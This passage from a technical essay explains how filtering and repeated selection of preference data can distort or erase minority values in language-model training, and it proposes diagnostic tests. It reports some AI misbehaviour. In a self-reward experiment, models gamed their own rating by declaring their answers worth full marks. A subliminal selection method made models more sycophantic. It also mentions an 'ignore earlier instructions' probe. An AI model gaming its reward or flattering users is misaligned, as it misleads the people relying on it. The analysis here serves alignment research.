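| Labels for the detailed answer | 400 | 216 |
| Share for the detailed answer | 40% | 51% |

The majority preference has reversed, even though the filter kept the correct split within each group. A model that could tell the groups apart by their wording might learn both preferences, but it would have fewer examples of how patients write.

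If the developer recorded each person's profession, they can easily undo the damage in this example. In the surviving data, physicians still choose the detailed answer 80% of the time and patients 30%. Weighting those rates by the two groups' true shares gives 40% again. This step fits the general definition in *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025), which counts a quantity as recoverable if it can be computed from the selected data together with outside information from a source without the selection.

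Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace their assumptions with versions that hold within each group, so physicians are compared only with other physicians. The developer still has to record the right traits. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) gives an example with three sets of variables that are each enough to remove confounding, but only one also allows recovery from selection bias. For example, profession might explain who asks which question, while fluency in English explains whose prompts survive a quality filter.

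Datasets seldom contain this information. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available datasets typically include the prompts, responses and labels. They often don't record which annotator received which task, and they usually include nothing about what annotators had seen beforehand or their state when they answered. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices, or inferring their aims from demographics and past interactions.

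Giving people prompts at random would remove the link between what they ask and what they prefer, but it wouldn't stop a majority from outvoting a minority with different needs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most say they would rather not see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This helps most users slightly but badly harms the students who need the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing fact, here the user's income, hidden context.

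### Comparisons that become rarer

Even if the surviving labels have exactly the right split for every pair of texts, a filter can change what the model learns by making some comparisons rarer than others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that with enough data DPO finds the implicit rewards *r* that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{comparisons}} n \times d_{\text{KL}}\big(p^{*} \,\|\, p_r\big)$$

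Here *n* is the number of times a comparison appears, *p** is the true probability that one response beats the other, *p_r* is the probability that the model's rewards imply, and *d*_KL measures the mismatch between these two probabilities. If the model can match every true probability, every mismatch falls to zero and the counts don't matter. If the model is too simple to match them all, the counts determine which comparisons it fits best.

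Their example has a best, a middling and a worst response, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The model starts by giving all three equal probability and has only one adjustable parameter. Raising it makes the middling response more likely and the best one less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so none of them are mistakes.

| Comparisons in the data | Probability of best | Probability of middling | Probability of worst | Average reward |
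|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 of each kind | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 5 best–middling, 5 best–worst, 50 middling–worst | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

With unbalanced counts, the best response becomes the least likely of the three, and the average reward falls below its starting point. The 50 comparisons between middling and worst correctly favour the middling response, but the model can make that response more likely only by making the best one less likely. From the formula, the reversal happens once the middling–worst comparisons outnumber each of the others by about 3.65 to 1. (Balanced counts don't produce a perfect result either, since the worst response still ends up more likely than the middling one.)

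A filter could easily produce such counts. Suppose a team starts with 50 comparisons of each kind and keeps all those between middling and worst but only a random tenth of the others, leaving 5, 5 and 50. This filter ignores the labels and passes the swap test, but it reverses which response the model favours.

A large language model could easily fit three responses to one prompt, so this toy example may exaggerate the problem. Gopalan and colleagues argue that real models are still too constrained to match every preference across all prompts. Their alternative to DPO, AuxDPO, gives each response in the training data an adjustable offset to absorb the mismatch, and it favours the best response under either set of counts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The model answered 25.4% of the questions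 correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. These results fit their explanation, but the offsets might also help by absorbing noisy labels.

A larger reward model doesn't help when the mismatch comes from fitting one reward function to people who disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if comparisons are sampled evenly, preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating the alternatives. This holds even for a model that can assign any reward to any response. The average depends on how often each alternative appears, so filtering the comparisons can change the ranking.

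Suppose people choose between a short answer, a detailed answer and a bare referral to a doctor. The short answer beats the detailed one 60% of the time and the referral 55% of the time, while the detailed answer beats the referral 90% of the time. (This happens if 50% of people rank them short, detailed, referral; 35% detailed, referral, short; 10% referral, short, detailed; and 5% detailed, short, referral.) If each pair is compared equally often, the detailed answer gets the highest reward because it beats the referral so often. Now suppose a filter keeps only a tenth of the comparisons between the detailed answer and the referral, whatever their labels, because that preference seems settled. The short answer then gets the highest reward. The model's predicted chance that the detailed answer beats the referral also falls from about 75% to 53%, although people's preferences haven't changed.

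A model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one wins is less affected by how the training responses were selected. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model's scores depend on the distribution of responses in its training data, because it scores each response relative to the others. A pairwise model can learn a separate prediction for each comparison, and they say it essentially doesn't depend on that distribution. DPO doesn't have this advantage, because its implicit reward scores one response at a time.

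### Pairs with no chance of survival

Positivity requires every kind of pair in the target population to have some chance of being kept. If a filter always deletes questions about end-of-life care, the remaining data contain no labels about them, but the filter may still satisfy Rubin's definition of missing at random. Frauen and colleagues therefore list positivity as a separate assumption, and note that a developer can guarantee it by design, for instance by choosing some comparisons at random.

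No dataset can contain every possible text, so positivity cannot hold literally. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose a weaker version, called latent positivity. It requires every combination of the features that affect people's preferences to have some chance of appearing, and assumes that those features capture everything that matters to the reader. A model can then predict preferences about a new text from other texts with the same features. Some combinations are naturally rare, such as an answer that is both complete and concise.

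Rare combinations can do harm without being entirely absent. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets from UltraFeedback in which truthfulness and instruction following were correlated to different degrees, with labels that depended on both. They then tested the reward models on new examples with the same correlation, and on examples where it was negative:

| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
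|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar examples barely changed, so an ordinary validation set would have done little to reveal the problem. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, already close to the value in the third row. Keeping only pairs whose winner is better on every measure would probably raise the correlation, because it removes the cases in which the two qualities conflict.

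Another of their experiments tested the case where one group never judges a certain kind of prompt. They used Anthropic's comparisons, where annotators judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and added synthetic labels for the reverse combinations. When each aim appeared only with its own prompts in training, three different reward models all scored just under 55% on the reverse combinations, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose as the training data included more of the missing combinations. The two models that processed the text separately from the annotator's aim did better than the simplest model, but only when training included some of those combinations.

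Positivity can also fail for only one of the two labels. A hard margin cut always discards the physician's label but keeps the opposite label for the same texts. The selection is then not ignorable, and weighting the remaining pairs using their retention probabilities can't correct it, because no pair with the physician's label remains for those texts.

### Questions to put to a pipeline

The questions below are ordered by how much trouble a bad answer causes for the labels themselves. Answering the first two requires only the selection rule and the training records.

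1. Does the rule use the label? This includes the loss, the signed margin, and anything the annotator reported along with the choice, such as confidence. If it does, assume that the selection can't be ignored, work out the two retention probabilities for a sample of pairs, and go straight to question 4. If the model's own score produced the label, there is no independent label to protect, and the data can't show what people prefer however carefully the team filters them.

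2. Did the scoring model train on these labels? If it did, the rule depends on the label even when the formula doesn't mention it. The remedy is to score every pair again with models that haven't trained on it. If the scoring model trained on other pairs, check that those pairs are still in the dataset.

3. Are annotator traits recorded? If they are, compare the share of pairs that survives in each group. Equal shares are reassuring only for the traits on record. Unequal shares mean that the filter has changed whose preferences the data represent, which the developer can correct if the groups' true shares are known. If there are no records, a rule that uses only the texts may still have shifted the balance between groups, and the surviving labels can't rule this out. Random assignment of prompts to annotators makes the problem much less likely, so it is worth asking whether the team did this.

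4. Is any retention probability zero? If so, no weighting of the surviving pairs can restore what is missing. The developer has to collect new labels, rely on a model of the unseen preferences, or openly narrow the target population to the cases the data cover. If every probability is above zero and known, weighting can correct the split, although a label with a 1% chance of survival would need a weight of 100, and a handful of such labels could then dominate the estimate.

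A rule that passes all four can still change how often each kind of comparison appears. To check for this, the team would need to count each kind before and after filtering. If the proportions have changed a lot, they would then train one model on the filtered pairs and another on a random sample of the same size, and see whether the two models rank responses differently. Deng and colleagues' rule, which keeps pairs with similar relevance scores, is a good candidate for this check because it uses neither the label nor a model trained on the label.

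## What happens when selection is repeated

Most of the calculations so far apply a filter once, but many pipelines apply it repeatedly. SeRA rescores its pairs in every round after the first, and in self-rewarding training the latest model labels each new batch. By the second round, the scoring model has learned from the data kept in the first, so the labels lost in one round affect which labels the next round removes.

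### One divided question over several rounds

Extending the medical example to several rounds requires two more assumptions: each round has 10,000 new labels from the same population, and training makes the model's probability for each answer equal to that answer's share of the kept labels. As before, the model starts with a probability of 0.8 for the short answer (A), which is odds of 4 to 1 over the detailed answer (B).

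As in the one-round example, a soft filter (one that keeps each label with the probability the model gives it) multiplies the population's odds by the model's. After training, the result becomes the model's new odds:

$$\text{odds}_{t+1} = \text{odds}_{\text{population}} \times \text{odds}_t$$

If 70% of people prefer A, the model's odds for A grow by a factor of 7/3 every round. The table gives the model's probability for A in three populations, and the last column shows the result if the filter instead deletes every label with a loss above 1.

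| People who prefer A | Start | Soft filter, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Hard cut, any round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

When people are evenly split between A and B, their labels favour neither side, so under the soft filter the model's probability for A stays at 0.80 however many rounds are run. When 70% prefer B, the labels shift the model towards B, but too far. Its probability for A falls below the true share of 0.30 in the third round and reaches 0.12 in the fourth.

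The hard cut gives the same result for all three populations. The first round deletes every label for B, even when B has 7,000 of the 10,000 labels. Training only on A labels then pushes the model's probability for A towards 1, which further raises the loss on any future B label. Repeated hard filtering therefore preserves whatever preference the model started with, while repeated soft filtering exaggerates the majority's preference.

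The difference is a matter of degree. Suppose the retention probability is proportional to the model's probability raised to a power γ. Writing ℓ for log-odds, each round gives

$$\ell_{t+1} = \ell_{\text{population}} + \gamma\, \ell_t$$

With γ = 0 there is no filter, γ = 1 is the soft filter in the table, and a very large γ acts much like a hard cut. If γ is ½ and 70% of people prefer A, the model settles at 0.84 wherever it starts. This overstates the majority, but the model does not move all the way to A. If γ is 2, the result depends on where the model starts. When only 30% of people prefer A, a model that starts at 0.80 moves to 0.87 and then 0.95, while one that starts below 0.70 moves towards B.

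A hard cut can also look harmless in the first round. A model that starts undecided gives both labels a loss of 0.69, so the cut at 1 keeps everything and the model correctly learns that 70% prefer A. But this raises the loss of a B label to 1.20, so the second round deletes every B label. Percentile cuts carry a similar risk, because training tends to lower losses across the dataset, and the cutoff falls with them. A dissenting label whose loss stays the same may pass in the first round and fail in the third.

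Filtering only the data kept in the previous round, rather than the full data, moves the model toward the majority preference faster. If 70% prefer A and no new labels are added, the model's preference for A reaches 0.99 after two rounds of the soft filter, compared with 0.96 when each round filters the full data.

These calculations treat one question in isolation. A real model learns many questions at once and doesn't fit any of them exactly, so the predicted direction of these changes is more reliable than their predicted speed.

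### Retraining on chosen samples

The same multiplication appears in a theorem about models that learn from their own best outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) starts from how people use image generators. The software offers several pictures, the user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged pictures end up in datasets that train later models.

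In their analysis, the current model writes *K* candidates and a person picks one, with a probability proportional to *e*^*r*, where *r* is the candidate's reward. (With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry model.) The next model learns to produce exactly the distribution of picked candidates. As *K* grows, the probability of each output *x* changes by a simple rule:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

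If 70% of people prefer A to B, *e*^*r* is 7/3 times as large for A as for B, so each round multiplies the odds of producing A by 7/3. This matches the soft filter, except that people and the model swap roles. In the filter, the model's probabilities determine which of the labels supplied by people are kept, whereas in the theorem people choose among candidates sampled from the model.

Ferbach and colleagues also show that repeating this for *t* rounds is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback with a drift penalty of 1/*t*. The penalty for moving away from the original model therefore shrinks with each round, even if nobody changes a setting.

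Fewer candidates slow the process, because picking one of *K* can multiply an output's probability by at most *K* in a round. With two candidates per prompt, the model in the example would move from 0.80 to 0.86, 0.91 and 0.94 in successive rounds.

The theorem's main result concerns the average of *e*^*r* and its variance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

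Here *r*\* is the highest reward the starting model can reach. A person can improve on the model's average only when the candidates differ in reward, so the gain in each round depends on the variance. Because the average has a ceiling, the gains must shrink towards zero, and the variance must shrink with them. If *e*^*r* is 7 for A and 3 for B, and *K* is very large, the variance falls from 2.56 at the start to 1.40, 0.67 and 0.30 over the first three rounds. In the limit of many rounds, the model produces only outputs with the top reward.

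Repeated selection preserves the starting model's relative proportions among outputs that tie for the highest reward. When the population is evenly split, the two answers earn the same reward, so selection does not correct the model's initial imbalance between them, and the model stays at 0.80.

These results assume that the reward never changes, that one reward function describes everybody, and that the model can learn any distribution perfectly. They guarantee that the reward rises, but the reward measures only what the person choosing prefers, so it leaves out the preferences of a minority with different tastes.

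### What mixing in other data changes

Ferbach and colleagues then add a fixed supply of reference data to each round, either real data or samples from the initial model. The average of *e*^*r* still ends up above its value in the reference data if the reward varies there. They also prove a limit on how far the model can drift if picked samples make up less than 1/*K* of the training data. With two candidates and a third of the data picked, for example, no output can become more than twice as likely as in the reference data.

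With 16 candidates, the theorem guarantees stability only if picked samples make up less than a sixteenth of the data. DICE, which also uses 16 candidates, did best on one of its models with an even mix of old and new pairs. An even mix is much weaker protection than it sounds. However, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to DICE, which trains on pairs, and training without the guarantee isn't necessarily unstable.

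In the medical example, adding unfiltered labels also reduces the distortion from filtering but doesn't remove it. Suppose 70% of people prefer A and each round's training data combine labels from the soft filter with unfiltered labels. If half the data are unfiltered, the model's probability for A settles at 0.80 rather than reaching certainty. If only a tenth are unfiltered, it settles at 0.95.

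The effect of a hard cut is harder to dilute with unfiltered data. Suppose 70% prefer B, the model starts with a probability of 0.80 for A, and half of each round's data are unfiltered. The model then settles at 0.65 for A. At that point a label for B has a loss of 1.05, just above the cut, so the filter keeps deleting B labels. With 60% unfiltered data, the loss on B labels would fall below the cut, the filter would start keeping them, and the model would eventually exaggerate the preference for B.

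The content of the reference data matters as much as the amount. Samples from the initial model keep the trained model close to its original behavior, and older human labels that have already passed through a margin filter keep it close to the preferences that the filter let through. Only labels from the target population move the model back towards what people want.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, an image model generated 50,000 pictures, the team used an image classifier in place of a person to select 2,500 of them, and the model retrained on those. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds, as expected.

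A second test is closer to preference filtering. It used the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose as the reward, without specifying a class. The classes still became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When the team mixed in real photographs, with selected samples making up a third of the data, the classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off. This is decent evidence that a filter based on confidence can change the content of the data without anybody intending it. However, the experiment used images and included no human labels that a filter could delete.

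### Training on a known mixture of opinions

The multi-round calculation assumes that training reproduces the split in the kept labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested something close to that assumption on language models in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026). They used American survey questions whose most common answer differed between two groups. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

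For each comparison, the team built eleven training sets in which between 0% and 100% of the examples followed one group's answer, in steps of ten points. They reworded half the questions 25 times each for training and kept the other half for testing only. Llama, Qwen and OLMo base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then went through one of five training paths:

- supervised fine-tuning alone
- fine-tuning, then DPO
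- fine-tuning, then GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score better than the rest
- fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO
- fine-tuning, then GRPO, then DPO

In paths with several stages, the earlier stages used a balanced mixture and only the last was lopsided. The team then counted how often the model's answers matched each group. Amplification means the answers lean further towards one group than the training data did. The figures below are averages over the five paths, in percentage points. Negative figures mean the answers leaned less than the data.

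| Comparison | Model | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Llama | +12.1 | −5.4 |
| | Qwen | +11.5 | −5.3 |
| | OLMo | +11.6 | +0.8 |
| Education | Llama | +14.2 | −16.1 |
| | Qwen | +5.5 | −17.7 |
| | OLMo | +11.6 | −11.9 |
| Religion | Llama | +12.3 | −4.8 |
| | Qwen | +11.6 | −4.5 |
| | OLMo | +14.1 | −4.2 |

All three models exaggerated the imbalance in the data on questions that the training covered. On new questions, they leaned the same way as the data, but mostly by less. Anyone who assumes that a model matches its data will therefore underestimate the imbalance on questions the training covered and overestimate it on many new ones.

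A model that always gives its most likely answer would show some amplification automatically, because an answer with a 60% probability would be chosen 100% of the time. To check for this, Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full answer probabilities, and the amplification persisted. It was weakest in the paths that ended with GRPO. Having the model write out its reasoning before answering also brought the answers close to the original mixture.

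They then tested whether later training could undo a preference. They fine-tuned Llama on the eleven party mixtures, producing models whose answers ranged from almost fully Republican to almost fully Democratic, and then trained each model again. When the second stage was supervised fine-tuning, a roughly balanced mixture restored an even balance from any starting point. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they began, and bringing the most extreme ones back to the middle required DPO data with a clear majority from the opposing side. On some training paths that included GRPO, no mixture restored the balance for certain starting models.

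The DPO formula predicts the DPO part of this result. With labels split 50–50, the best-fitting signed margin is zero, as it already is when training starts from the reference model. If the reference is the lopsided model from the last stage, the new model that best fits balanced data is still lopsided. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't measure the model against a reference, so the best fit to balanced answers is an even split.

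Repeated DPO has a related problem even without a filter. If every round uses the latest model as its reference and fits the labels perfectly, unfiltered 70–30 labels multiply the odds of producing A by (7/3)^(1/β) each time. With β at 1 that is again 7/3, and with β at 0.1 it is nearly 4,800. Real training stops long before reaching such a fit, but it shifts the odds in the same direction. If a team discovers a bad filter after two rounds, the safest repair is probably to go back to a checkpoint from before the filter, because continuing DPO on a balanced dataset may preserve much of the damage.

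Early training also had effects that didn't show in the final answers. When a prompt told the Llama models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer, models that had been neutral throughout two stages switched answers on 58% of the relevant questions, compared with only 5–7% for models that had started out partisan and ended up neutral.

Preferences could also pass to another model through data that had nothing to do with opinions. Liu and colleagues had their lopsided models answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests, one each of commonsense, academic knowledge and arithmetic, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the lopsided models' preferences in every combination of training path, test and comparison. If one generation of a model labels the data for the next, removing contested topics from that data may not keep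 the next generation from inheriting a bias.

In these experiments, however, the researchers set the mixtures themselves, and no model selected any data. The training used multiple-choice answers instead of open-ended responses, and each group was represented only by its most common answer, even where the two groups' opinions were quite similar. The results show what can happen once data is imbalanced. A filter would first have to create that imbalance, and the researchers did not measure how large it would be.

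### When the model supplies its own reward

In the calculation, human labels eventually corrected the model under the soft filter if the majority disagreed with it. That correction disappears if the model judges its own work. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes how a model that is confidently wrong about a reasoning problem may give its own mistake too much reward and so reinforce it.

Filtering the data with the model's own answers can make such a problem worse. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write mathematics questions and then learn from them over several rounds. Invalid questions became more common from round to round, and a filter based on how consistently the model answered raised their share of the training data further. Of these studies, this one is the closest to repeated selection by the model in training, but it concerns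 mathematics, where a question is either valid or not. It suggests that a model filtering its own data can repeatedly select for the wrong thing, but doesn't show what would happen to people's values.

A small experiment from October 2026 went further and removed nearly all outside guidance. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter chat model, on 2,400 prompts that were mostly about the model itself, its welfare or moral dilemmas. After each answer, a follow-up message asked the model to choose its own reward from 0 to 9 and gave no criteria. GRPO used that number as the reward for the answer. The rating reply earned a reward only for naming a valid number, so the training didn't directly encourage higher ratings.

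Zhong ran this 60 times, with 30 runs for each of two versions of the follow-up message. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the trained models behaved very differently. Some claimed human-like feelings, one group of answers read like the speech of a Party loyalist, and others consisted of strings of hyphenated words. Some models seemed to game the rating by saying in the answer that it deserved full marks. The original model always identified itself as Qwen, while trained versions gave names including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

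The evenly split population suggests a possible explanation. With unlimited labels, the soft filter leaves the model at exactly 0.80. But if only 20 people label the question in each round, the filter keeps about ten labels, and A's share of them varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Because the population favours neither answer, the model has no tendency to return to its earlier position after a chance move. It drifts until one answer takes over, and another run could end with the opposite answer. In Zhong's experiment, the rater changed along with the answers, so a small chance difference early on could have affected every later rating.

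Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project, and most of its design choices weren't tested with comparison runs. The claims of consciousness are especially hard to interpret because many of the trained models tended to say "Yes" to any question. The experiment had no preference pairs, human labels or filter, so it can't show which dissenting labels a pipeline would lose.

Two runs of the same self-judging pipeline might lose different values. Fixed labels from outside the model may prevent much of this, since Gao and colleagues' models learned their pairs in nearly the same order when the random seed changed. A team that relies on self-generated rewards has less reason to expect such stability, so it should train with at least two seeds before assuming that its findings from one run hold for another.

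## Detecting which values were lost

Losses from filtering can compound from round to round, and later training may not reverse them, so a team should look for lost values before it filters a second time. The metrics teams usually watch can all improve while a value disappears, but six other tests can help detect the loss. They run roughly from least to most effort, and the later ones use records that the earlier ones create.

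### Why the usual metrics miss the loss

A win rate is an average, so small gains on many ordinary prompts can hide a large drop on the few that matter to one group. The filter and the judge may also fit the same groups badly, in which case the win rate is unlikely to show the harm. Reward models tend to match the same groups well or badly, and Elle found the agreement especially close for income groups, with an average correlation of 0.91.

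Running a validation set through the training filter introduces what medical researchers call verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease, describes how estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong when doctors select only some patients for a definitive diagnosis. In the earlier example, where a filter dropped 200 of the 300 labels favoring detailed answers, a model that always predicts "short" matches 70% of all the labels but 87.5% of the surviving ones.

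Validating on unfiltered labels helps only if the team checks the loss as well as the accuracy. A model trained on the filtered labels and one trained on all the labels both predict "short" every time, so both score 70% on the unfiltered labels. But the first model's average loss is 0.72, compared with 0.61 for the second, because it is far too confident about the 300 labels it gets wrong.

### Test 1: log every candidate pair

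For each pair, the log should contain the texts, the label, a code for the annotator, every score and the checkpoint that produced it, the cutoff in force at the time, and the reason the pipeline dropped the pair, if it did. In a pipeline with several stages, it helps to run every check on every pair, even after the pair has failed one. Otherwise the log shows only the first stage that each pair failed, and relaxing that stage will bring back fewer pairs than expected because later stages will drop some of them.

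When the model writes its own candidates, the team should save the unused responses too, because otherwise no one can check whether any of them was a detailed answer.

Djuhera and colleagues set a good example for such a log by publishing their annotations for all five datasets they filtered. The annotations include each prompt's task, difficulty, quality, language and safety, along with the reward scores, so anyone can apply a different cutoff and see which pairs it would remove.

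A log starts with the first record, so it misses anything the labelling format has already removed. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, accepting more than one response was the most common behaviour across 321 judgements. If the form had allowed only one winner, it would not have recorded that other responses were also acceptable.

Combining several people's labels into one before logging also loses information. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement between annotators. Training on every rating reduced a toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for the majority vote and 0.039 for requiring full consensus. (Requiring consensus probably also leaves fewer examples, which may explain part of the difference.) The log should therefore keep each annotator's label separately, even if training uses only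 the majority label.

### Test 2: compare retention by topic, feature and group

With a complete log, the team can calculate what share of pairs survives in each category. A related figure is the enrichment ratio, which Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, use to describe selected training data. For a category *a*,

$$\text{enrichment}(a) = \frac{\text{share of kept pairs in } a}{\text{share of all candidates in } a} = \frac{\text{retention rate of } a}{\text{overall retention rate}}$$

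If a filter keeps half of all pairs but only 20% of those whose winner admits uncertainty, the ratio for admitting uncertainty is 0.4. Ratios for common features can't rise far. If a feature is present in 60% of the candidates, its ratio can't exceed 1.67 even if every kept pair has it, so the retention rates are worth reporting too.

Errors in classifying the pairs push the ratio towards 1, especially for rare features. Suppose a feature occurs in 10% of candidates and 5% of kept pairs, so its true ratio is 0.5. A classifier that is wrong 10% of the time in both directions will report 18% and 14%, which gives a ratio of 0.78. Zeng and colleagues correct for this by checking the classifier against a few hundred human annotations. With false positive rate *f* and false negative rate *g*, the corrected share is

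$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - f}{1 - f - g}$$

Topics are the easiest category to check and probably the least informative. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) describes a strict filter that kept 1,871 of 54,236 candidates (about 3.5%). The pairs it kept covered 184 of 200 topic clusters, compared with 187 for a random subset of the same size. But a cluster counts as covered if even one of its pairs is kept, and a filter could keep every topic while removing one side of every disagreement within each topic.

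Response features are closer to values, but a team that picks them in advance will find only the losses it already suspected. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, present a way to discover them:

1. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a small network called a sparse autoencoder to describe each difference using about four of 32 features.
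3. Ask a language model to name each feature from examples, and keep the names that correctly identify the feature in other pairs.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

In votes on LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, Markdown formatting such as headings and lists raised a response's win rate by 19 points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. In Anthropic's early comparisons, by contrast, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points.

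Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure, because its paired responses differ in the relevant feature, from those its annotators actually express. The same distinction can be used to check a filter, by finding the features once in all the candidates and then examining the kept pairs. If a feature varies among the candidates but hardly varies in the kept pairs, the filter has made that preference impossible to measure. If the feature still varies but its effect on winning has changed, the filter has probably altered the balance of labels. The paper compares whole datasets, so this use is untested. The method also misses some preferences. Its features gave about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, and the researchers excluded mathematics and coding because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct.

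Comparing annotator groups is the most direct way to check whose values survive, but it requires records that many developers don't keep or publish. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites the finding that developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022, and calls for developers to release each annotator's labels.

Earlier studies of web-text filters show how to proceed with partial information. *AboutMe* (2024) grouped websites by how their owners described themselves, then checked whose pages were kept when a filter took only the top tenth and whose were removed when it cut the bottom tenth. It makes sense to test both cutoffs because a group can be common in the middle of a ranking but rare at the top. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) inferred the demographic groups associated with images and captions, and acknowledged that such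 inferences are noisy. When some annotators' groups are unknown, the team should report them as a separate category, because excluding them would be another form of selection.

Another way to group annotators is by how often they agree with everyone else, which requires no personal information. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models built to predict individual annotators did better on those with popular opinions, and that having more labels from a person made no significant difference. An average for "physicians" could therefore look acceptable even if the filter removes most labels from physicians who disagree with their colleagues.

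With 200 topics and a 5% significance level, about ten will look unusual by chance, so the team should correct for the number of comparisons. A low retention rate doesn't prove that a value was lost, because some categories contain more garbled or mistaken pairs than others.

The reverse error is more worrying, because a filter can change a model's values while every category looks normal. Hu, Koyejo and Potts demonstrated this with a method called logit-linear selection, which Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, had introduced. It scores each pair by how much an instruction *s*, such as "always agree with the user", increases a model's preference for the labelled winner:

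$$w = \log\frac{p(y_w \mid x, s)}{p(y_l \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p(y_l \mid x)}$$

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model chose 25,000 of 740,000 ordinary preference pairs in this way, after adjusting the scores for length. Models trained with DPO on those pairs became more sycophantic than models trained with DPO on a random subset, and the effect carried over to models from other families. The selected pairs generally look unrelated to the instruction. Aden-Ali and colleagues explain that each pair correlates only very weakly with the trait, but thousands of weak correlations in the same direction add up.

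The score *w* has the same form as DPO's signed margin with β set to 1, with the instructed model in place of the model in training and the same model without the instruction in place of the reference. A filter that keeps the pairs with the highest signed margins may therefore reinforce whatever distinguishes the current model from its reference, even when the pairs seem unrelated to that difference. This is an inference, since neither team tested an ordinary margin filter.

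### Test 3: compare labels on matched texts

If kept and dropped pairs contain different kinds of text, their labels will differ for that reason alone. To isolate the filter's effect on labels, the team should compare pairs with similar texts, such as medical questions where one answer is short and the other detailed. Pairs labeled by several annotators are ideal, because every label applies to the same text.

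Suppose 1,000 such labels split 700 to 300 in favour of the short answer and go through the earlier soft filter, which keeps 80% of the labels for the short answer and 20% of those for the detailed one:

| | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer preferred | 560 | 140 |
| Detailed answer preferred | 60 | 240 |
| Share preferring short | 90% | 37% |

If the selection were ignorable, the two shares would differ only by chance. The distortion in the table shifts the best-fitting margin by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

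For looser matches, the team can fit a regression that predicts the winner from features such as length and jargon, and check whether the effect of each feature differs between kept and dropped pairs. If the regression leaves out a relevant feature, a difference between the texts can look like a difference in preferences.

The comparison shows which way the filter shifted the data, but not whether the dropped labels were mistakes. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar comparison for the opposite purpose, treating low agreement between a prompt's labels and a model's scores as a sign of possible mislabelling. A cluster of dissenting labels would also agree poorly with the scores, so the team needs to ask annotators again before deciding whether it has found mistakes or dissent.

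This test requires the dropped pairs to have labels that don't come from the model's own score. It won't work if the pipeline filters pairs before anyone labels them.

### Test 4: keep a random-retention sample

A random-retention sample fills part of that gap. Before the filter runs, the team randomly selects a small share of the candidates to keep and label regardless of their scores.

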